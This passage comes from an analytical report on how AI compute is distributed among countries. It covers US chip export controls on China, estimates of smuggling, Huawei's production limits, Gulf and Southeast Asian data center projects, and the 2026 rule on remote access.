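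Hilbert's cycle of early leads and catching up could therefore apply to AI compute too. Each new generation of chips gives other countries a chance to gain share if they can buy the chips. In broadband, countries that were catching up could usually buy the same equipment as the leaders. China cannot legally buy the best AI chips, so the catching up that made it the leader in bandwidth is the part of the cycle least likely to repeat.

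### Which causes carry over

The need to build near subscribers was the main limit on any one country's share of bandwidth, but it applies to only part of AI compute. The causes that apply fully to both are more useful for explaining why most countries have little compute than for predicting which country will have the most.

| Cause | Does it carry over from bandwidth to compute? | Will a few countries hold most of it? | Will they be the same countries? | Will the leader stay ahead? |
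|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for capital | Yes, but foreign companies can pay for a host's data centers | More likely, since few can invest enough | Small countries can join with foreign money | Favors the United States, home of the largest investors |
| Long-lived sites | Yes, for buildings and power connections | More likely | Favors existing hosts | Favors the United States |
| New generations of equipment | Yes, if other countries can buy them | Little effect | Gives newcomers a chance | The leader has to keep buying |
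| Location of users | Only for some inference | More likely, since population no longer limits a country's share | Countries with few people can join | The United States can lead with 4% of the world's people |
| Electricity and waits for connection | No, this matters mainly for compute | Less likely if the main hubs run short of power | Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf could gain | A risk for the United States unless companies build their own supply |
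| Chokepoints in supply | No, telecom buyers had more choice | More likely while governments refuse some buyers | Depends on who has permission to buy | Protects the American lead over China |
| Short useful life of chips | No, cables last for decades | Little effect | A country cut off from new chips soon drops out | The lead could disappear quickly if supply stopped |

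## Export controls as a test of whether policy fixes national shares

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Bandwidth never faced restrictions on this scale. While China was becoming the largest holder of installed bandwidth, its operators could buy from Swedish, Finnish and Chinese suppliers, and the American ban that halted ZTE came after Hilbert's data end. The chip controls are a kind of natural experiment, in which an event that researchers did not arrange changes conditions for one group. If a government can hold down another country's share of compute, the effect should be visible in China.

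### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American policy has changed direction several times, and since 2025 China has restricted imports of some of the same chips.

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | License requirement for advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | United States | Tighter limits that cover more chips |
| December 2024 | United States | Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory |
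| January 2025 | United States | Worldwide licensing rule with national caps |
| April 2025 | United States | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | United States | Announcement that it will not enforce the worldwide rule |
| July 2025 | United States | Permission to sell the H20 again |
| After July 2025 | China | Restrictions on H20 imports |
| January 2026 | United States | Case-by-case licenses for the more powerful H200 |
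| August 2026 | China | First approvals to import the H200 |
| November 2026 | United States | Controls on data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies |

Earlier American controls applied to chip-making equipment or to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019, but the October 2022 rule applied to every chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, and after the Commerce Department tightened the limits in 2023, it designed the even weaker H20.

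The H20 shows how much export controls can achieve by limiting chip quality without stopping trade. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power. Chinese buyers could later order the H200 for about $27,000, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At that price, $18 billion would have bought about 670,000 H200s, each of which does arithmetic as fast as an H100. On paper, the rules cut the computing power Chinese companies got for their money by about two thirds. The loss was smaller in practice for companies running finished models, because the H20 has fast memory.

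The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rule issued in January 2025, would have limited national shares directly. A large middle group of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, would have faced a cap on imports of advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. That is a quarter of the chips in Colossus and about 0.3% of the world's AI compute. No country in the group could have become a large holder without special licenses for particular sites.

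The rule would have been the best available test of whether policy can fix national shares, but the test never took place. American companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

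Policy toward China was just as unsettled. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume the sales to get China to ship rare earth minerals again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and the sales did not resume.

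President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of H200 chips to China, and BIS issued the rule the next month. The rule limits exports to China to half the number of chips shipped to American customers. IFP estimates that this would allow up to a million H200s, while Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. Sellers must also certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer.

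In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China approved its first imports in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

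Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then the acting chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, they would cost about $16 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted them all in that quarter's sales, and the 600,000 figure may be too high.

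The newest American rule extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It applies when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster. The abandoned country caps used the same unit, and converting it the same way puts the threshold at only about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rules may well change again. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed its own bill on remote access, and that some senators want Congress to review licenses for chip sales to China.

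### What the controls did to China's share

China's measured share fell after the controls began, from perhaps 40% of recorded clusters in early 2022 to 15% in March 2025.

The controls do not explain all of the fall in China's share. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight weeks after the first rule, and American companies began spending far more on chips, so China's share would have fallen even if its companies had kept buying at their old rate. Chinese companies also had less income to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Some of that difference may come from a lack of compute, since a company with too few chips cannot serve as many customers.

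The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because we can't observe China with the same companies and demand but no controls. Comparing China with the rest of the world doesn't solve this, because the controls affected other countries too. Chips that Nvidia could not sell in China went to other buyers, mostly American, so the policy raised the American share while it lowered China's. Chinese companies also prepared for new restrictions by stockpiling more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rules took effect, which delayed much of the damage until 2026.

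The table gives rough benchmarks for the share China would have under three assumptions. The first uses the finding that China has 18% of the world's AI chips. The second adds the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered to both the world total and the 1.9 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. The third uses China's share of data center electricity.

| Assumption | China | United States |
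|---|---|---|
| Measured shares, by hosting | 10% | 72% |
| China's chips are as powerful as the average elsewhere | 18% | about 66% |
| China receives all the H200s it ordered | about 20% | about 64% |
| AI compute follows data center electricity | 25% | 45% |

None of these isolates the effect of the controls. Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need, and most data center electricity has historically gone to ordinary computing. But all three put China at roughly twice its present share or a little more, with the United States still well ahead. The controls may therefore have cut China's share to about half of what it could have been, but they probably do not explain why the United States leads.

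The two reversals are a better test than the long-term trend because American permission changed within a few months while most other conditions stayed the same. If American rules had been the only limit on China's purchases, legal sales should have risen quickly each time. But H20 sales did not resume in 2025, and in 2026 Beijing kept most of the H200s out. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute by about a third.

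Since the middle of 2025, China's share has depended on both the American and Chinese governments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The earlier American restrictions probably strengthened that preference by showing that Washington could cut off supplies. If so, lifting a control does not fully undo its effects.

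National shares of AI compute are hard to extrapolate because a single policy decision can change them quickly. If Beijing admitted the chips in Hong Kong, China's share would rise by several percentage points. China's gains in bandwidth, by contrast, came from millions of households getting better connections, which no official could have reversed quickly.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

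The test is also imperfect because some of the banned chips reached China anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nobody records the total, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China.

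The first method starts with indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal channels in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. Epoch AI reduces the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, the true total would be 520,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.3 million, and at 80% it would be about 160,000. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values and gets a median of about 530,000. It bases its central detection rate of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate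 fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

The second method estimates sales inside China. For 2024, it assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, values near the middle of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, they sold 120,000 in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the year's total would be about 146,000. The full calculation for both years gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

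Epoch AI combines the two and gives somewhat more weight to the first, because it rests on specific cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute, and the interval runs from about a fifth to well over half.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI's second method also draws on CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports, so an error in those reports would affect every estimate.

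Trade records are a different kind of source and provide a partial check on the total estimate. Juniewicz found a gap between China's and Malaysia's records worth about 90,000 chips, well below that total, as expected for a single route. The gap does not prove smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the next destination, so a legal shipment through a third place can appear in one country's records and not the other's.

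Smuggling also responds to the rules. The Financial Times reported sales of over $1 billion of banned chips in China between April and July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what legal H20 sales had supplied per quarter over the previous year or so. Some of the smuggled chips would have arrived anyway, so not all of them replaced lost H20s, but the ban clearly cut China's supply by less than the fall in legal sales.

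The controls still affected buyers who got around them, because a smuggled chip could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

### What limits Huawei's output

China can escape the controls permanently only by making its own chips, and Huawei is its leading chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also six to seven times as powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6%.

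The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches almost the same result with more generous assumptions. It assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, yet still estimates that their total computing power will be only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. The percentage falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

Two controlled inputs set the limit. One is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips for 2026 by where their memory comes from:

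| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half use slower memory, which suits the part of inference that processes a user's request but is much less suited to producing the answer.

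Lithography is the other limit. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to create fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference by putting more silicon in each package, but larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, and a larger package wastes more when one part fails.

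Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 has the main difficulty shifting from memory to lithography. It assumes that Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The total gap is Nvidia's advantage in memory multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
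| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

This is the source of the projection that Huawei's output will be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI's 4% figure for 2026 is not directly comparable, because it includes the foreign stockpile, smuggled memory and the slower Chinese memory, all of which the 1% leaves out. Without them, Huawei would be at about half a percent in 2026, so its position improves by 2028, from a very low base. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips with the slower memory, but the company could change those plans if the shortage continued.

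If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Without that extra memory, its output would be 1% of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic, or 3.2% measured by memory speed.

Estimates of current Chinese production differ more than the agreement between Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests. IFP calculates that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make domestically in 2026, which implies an output of 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. The difference may come largely from how the two organizations count chips with foreign parts. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers are also increasing production, although they compete with Huawei and one another for the same domestic memory.

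By any of these figures, China could not maintain its present share of AI compute through domestic production alone. Nvidia accounts for about 60% of the world's AI compute. If it also supplied that share of the compute added in 2026, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be a little over 2% of the total added, far below China's current 10% share.

### The argument from network equipment

Critics of the controls cite Huawei as their own telecommunication precedent. The company became the world's largest supplier of network equipment, and American officials later spent years trying to persuade other governments to remove its equipment. Critics argue that if the United States withholds AI chips, buyers will turn to Huawei again and will be hard to win back. Microsoft president Brad Smith made this comparison with Huawei's mobile networks in Senate testimony in May 2025. Huang has argued more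 broadly for selling to China, and told an interviewer in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, Technopolis News reports.

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei has too few chips to take over foreign markets. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations bases his case for keeping the controls largely on Huawei's production figures. IFP adds that sales to China can leave fewer chips for American companies. Some politicians object to the sales on security grounds. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

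Huawei's success in network equipment is not a very good precedent for AI chips. Huawei won most of its customers while Ericsson and Nokia were free to sell to the same operators. It succeeded because it could supply good equipment in large quantities at low prices, which it cannot yet do with AI chips. Its record in network equipment is therefore better evidence of what it might do once it has enough chips than of what happens when a rival withholds them.

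In 2026 Huawei does not have enough chips to meet demand in China. Chinese companies' reported orders for H200s came to more than twice Huawei's annual output, measured in H100-equivalents. If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, that would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the size of Colossus. Exports on that scale would make little difference to the world market, but they could matter in a small country, where a single project of that size might be the largest site. Huawei could therefore gain a few politically important customers long before it had a large share of global sales.

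The argument is stronger for third countries than for China. Beijing limits how many American chips Chinese companies may import and has recently allowed very few, so Nvidia cannot count on winning the market back even with American permission. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil face no such limit from their own governments. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November 2026 rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, and Technopolis News suggests that the rule may push some data centers toward rival chipmakers.

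Huawei could not replace most of those sales soon. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Even if Huawei exported every chip, that revenue would be about a quarter of the lower Jefferies estimate. Buyers who lose access to Nvidia are more likely to wait, do without, or buy from another American designer if they can get a license than to turn to Huawei.

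The production figures also weaken the opposing argument that making chips for China reduces American compute. IFP argues that because an H200 needs three quarters as much of the scarce memory as Nvidia's newer B200, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as powerful, the lost computing power would be about 1.7 times what China gained.

If Nvidia sold China a million H200s, the United States would lose about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a time, or 7% of Nvidia's output in 2026. China would gain a million H100-equivalents, more than half of what it had at the end of 2025. The sales would narrow the American lead mainly because China's gain would be so much larger relative to the compute it already has. This calculation applies only to newly made chips. IFP finds only weak evidence that selling chips already in Nvidia's warehouses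 would deprive American customers, whose demand for new H200s had collapsed by late 2025.

Huang's side has a stronger case about what happens inside China. Each H200 that stays out gives a Chinese company more reason to buy from Huawei, and the revenue pays for research and new factories. The software could improve too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with Huawei's own engineers present, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. If the controls force more developers to work through such problems, Huawei will learn how to fix them. But Beijing's import limits have the same effect, and still would if Washington dropped every control.

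How the dispute develops in the 2030s depends on whether China can expand production. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a protected home market and vast production capacity give China lasting advantages, which the United States can match only by combining its demand with that of its allies. Huawei had much the same advantages in network equipment. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but about as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. With that output, Huawei could supply China and have many chips left to export.

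## Cases of compute moving between jurisdictions

Export controls mostly act on new chips. National shares of compute can also change because companies build in a different country, ship chips they already own, or send their work to somebody else's chips abroad. The work is far more mobile than bandwidth, because a developer can copy it to another country in less than a day, while a broadband line works only at the subscriber's home. The buildings and chips are much less mobile, since a large data center takes years to open in a new country and moving a working cluster would probably take months.

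### New data centers in the Gulf

The best-known attempt to bring AI compute to a new country is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the start of construction on its first gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads a consortium that includes American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, at $30 billion.

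Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that by early December 2026, about nineteen months after the announcement, the campus had two finished buildings for its first 200 megawatts. That is 4% of the announced capacity. The capacity in use could be lower, since a finished building may be waiting for chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity at the start of 2026. The whole campus would equal a sixth of that, and the two finished buildings less than 1%.

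The full campus would be an extreme example of a small country hosting compute for others, since the UAE has about 0.1% of the world's people. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first gigawatt alone would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The other four gigawatts would therefore need customers abroad. Electricity could become a problem even in a country known for cheap energy. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

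In return for American permission to buy Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Some of the Gulf's money adds to compute in the United States, which offsets part of any shift toward the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts and would fill only about a third of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi.

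Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has even larger plans. According to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, the company intends to build more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 80 megawatts, a little over 1% of the plan. Humain could borrow more or ask customers to pay in advance, so the small first round doesn't mean the plan will fail, but it is too early to count the 6 gigawatts as Saudi compute.

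### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video identifying Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map that purportedly showed its location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

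Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction, and two sources said the facilities with the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review. The two accounts are compatible, because the sources also expected the first phase to go ahead at its original site with some extra protection.

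The owners had a very strong reason to move the first phase, since a hostile army had published a map of the site, but they chose to keep it there and protect it. This suggests that data centers are hard to move. Only the unbuilt parts of the project were likely to go elsewhere, and even those would stay in the UAE. Spreading them out would make the project harder to destroy, much as having many telegraph routes made Britain hard to isolate in the First World War, but every site would still be under Emirati law.

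The war could have a larger effect through money. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of compute. But it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Gulf investors also pay for data centers in the United States, so a shortage of their money would not necessarily raise the American share of compute.

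Gulf governments had also promoted the region to investors as safe. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for them. Humain says its plans are still on schedule, but it has a reason to say so because it is trying to raise $2.5 billion. Its sites' power use in a year or two will be better evidence.

### Malaysia and Europe

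Johor is a stronger case than the Gulf because many of its data centers are already running. It grew partly because Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022, and companies that wanted to serve the area built in Malaysia instead. Within a few years Johor went from having hardly any data centers to being what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate is the world's second largest AI hub. A restriction in one country can therefore move a lot of investment to a neighbor, although this takes several years and the neighbor needs to have land, power and good connections ready.

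*O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American and Chinese companies are investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centers, and describes the pressure on local resources. Malaysia doesn't control the supply of American chips or the demand from Chinese developers, which have kept the boom going.

Both came into doubt in November 2026, when the United States began to require licenses for chip exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, a Chinese business report, quotes an industry insider who says Nvidia told partners such as Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily suspend its server shipments to all of these countries except Brazil. Lenders have also become cautious. When one company with a Malaysian data center and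 many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the process to investigate further.

A second insider told Yicai that the region could not use all its computing capacity without Chinese customers. If this is right, Malaysia could lose much of its growth even if all its existing chips stayed. Current data centers would look for other customers, and companies would cancel or postpone new ones. These sources were unnamed and spoke within two weeks of the rule, so their comments are better evidence of what the industry fears than of what will happen.

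US export controls are less of an obstacle in Europe, where buyers can generally import Nvidia chips without individual licenses, but construction is still slow. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. This forecast assumes that companies will complete most of their announced projects, although some may never be built. Europe 2031 also projects that if European governments adopted a more ambitious policy in 2026, most of the extra capacity would not arrive until 2030 or 2031.

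One of the largest French projects is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, near Paris. Its backers include Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral, a French state bank and MGX, an Emirati investment fund. They announced it in May 2025 and planned to open it in 2028. The chips would be in France, but the project would be partly Emirati-owned.

The table compares what companies have announced with the latest progress.

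| Place | Announced | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | Two finished buildings for 200 megawatts |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Over 6 gigawatts | Seeking a first $2.5 billion |
| Europe, all known projects | Almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 | About 2 gigawatts in operation |

Announcements also get more attention when they come from unexpected places. A new gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is reported internationally, unlike another building at an existing site in Virginia or Texas, which gets mostly local coverage. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the existing stock. The Gulf campuses and the boom in Johor were already well known by then, so anyone estimating national shares from headlines would have expected the American share to be falling.

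### Moving chips that are already installed

Transport is a small part of the cost of moving a cluster. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. If air freight costs $10 per kilogram, flying the server to another continent costs about $160 per chip, while the hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip.

Lost income is a bigger expense. An H100 earned about $2.35 an hour after basic running costs in September 2026, so three months out of service would cost its owner about $5,000. The owner also needs a building with enough power and cooling at the new site. An owner that has such a building will usually do better to fill it with new chips and leave the old ones running where they are. Moving a cluster makes sense mainly when new chips are unavailable, or when the old site has lost its power, customers or legal right to operate.

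Bitcoin mining shows what can happen in that last situation. The machines that earn new bitcoins do nothing but repeat one calculation, and before 2021 most of them were in China. When the Chinese government banned mining that year, many owners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries. The American share of the world's mining roughly doubled between April and August. Some of the increase came from new machines, but installed machines also moved between countries within months.

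AI clusters would be harder to move than mining machines, because the chips in a training cluster need very fast connections to one another and the newest ones need liquid cooling. A mining machine works just as well alone, with electricity, a fan and an ordinary internet connection. Older AI servers that run trained models one request at a time are more like mining machines, so they are the most likely to cross a border.

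It is hard to know how often compute already moves between jurisdictions. The eBay prices in *DumpsterCluster* show that a second-hand market exists, but no one can tell from a listing for one chip whether a whole cluster has moved. Companies hold ceremonies for new data centers but have no reason to publicize the sale of old servers, so news coverage makes new projects look more common than they are and probably makes legal resales look less common. Illegal moves leave more of a record because investigators look for them. For example, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

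American law still applies to chips after their first sale. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also applies when an owner re-exports chips, transfers them within a country, or changes their use so that they begin to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. It applies even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original export, or if the chips have been built into a foreign-made server. A Malaysian company that wants to sell its used Nvidia servers to an Indonesian one would have to consider who the Indonesian company's customers are. The United States can't physically stop the sale, but it can refuse to let either company buy more chips.

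### Renting chips abroad

Copying a model and its training data to another country is far quicker. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 27 minutes. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text (a token is a short piece of a word) come to about 60 terabytes and would take around 13 hours. The developer also has to find enough available chips in the new country, and in a shortage it may have to sign a contract for several years. Tencent's reported agreement with Oracle lasts five years. A contract that long might commit the customer to one site for longer than the chips stay useful for leading models.

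Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad because American officials did not count remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), by an American law firm, traces this policy to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the agency confirmed in 2014. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export law because no chip crossed a border.

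Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, any company headquartered in China has needed an American license to receive advanced chips, even at a site in another country. ByteDance therefore needed a license to install advanced Nvidia chips in its own Malaysian data center. It could still rent the same chips from another owner nearby, because the law restricted Chinese ownership of the chips but not Chinese use.

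It is now disputed whether all of these rentals were lawful. The November rule also includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

A single contract can involve several countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report about Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. A count by location would assign these chips to Indonesia, a count by user would assign them to China, and a count by owner would assign them to Britain if Nscale owns them. Even if each GB300 were only as fast as an H100, the 6,000 chips would be about eight times the new rule's threshold.

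ByteDance has also invested in its own overseas sites. In 2026, Thailand approved its plan to spend 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) on servers and other infrastructure for TikTok, Yicai Global reports. At Stargate UAE's price, this would buy about 0.8 gigawatts of AI compute, but the real figure is probably much lower because a video service also needs many ordinary servers. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance may therefore be allowed to run TikTok's recommendations on chips that it can't use to train a new language model.

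### What happens when the rental stops

The rule is too recent to show its full effect, but the first reports suggest that companies have nowhere else to run much of the displaced work. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, describes overseas rental as a crucial workaround for Chinese companies that wanted to train advanced models. The developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year.

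Among the larger companies, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Chinese suppliers may now get as much as half of its budget for buying and renting those chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and TSMC has suspended some orders from Chinese chip designers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026, and Alibaba may reduce its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers.

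These companies have an interest in showing either that the rule hurts them or that they can cope with it, and several details come from unnamed sources. The reported delays are still plausible. If work were perfectly mobile, Chinese developers would have moved it to other chips within days and kept their release dates, but suitable chips are scarce and the rule applies to data centers in every country.

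How much of the work has to stop depends on enforcement. Existing data centers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Reuters' sources say Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Stan lists import restrictions and further license requirements among the possible penalties.

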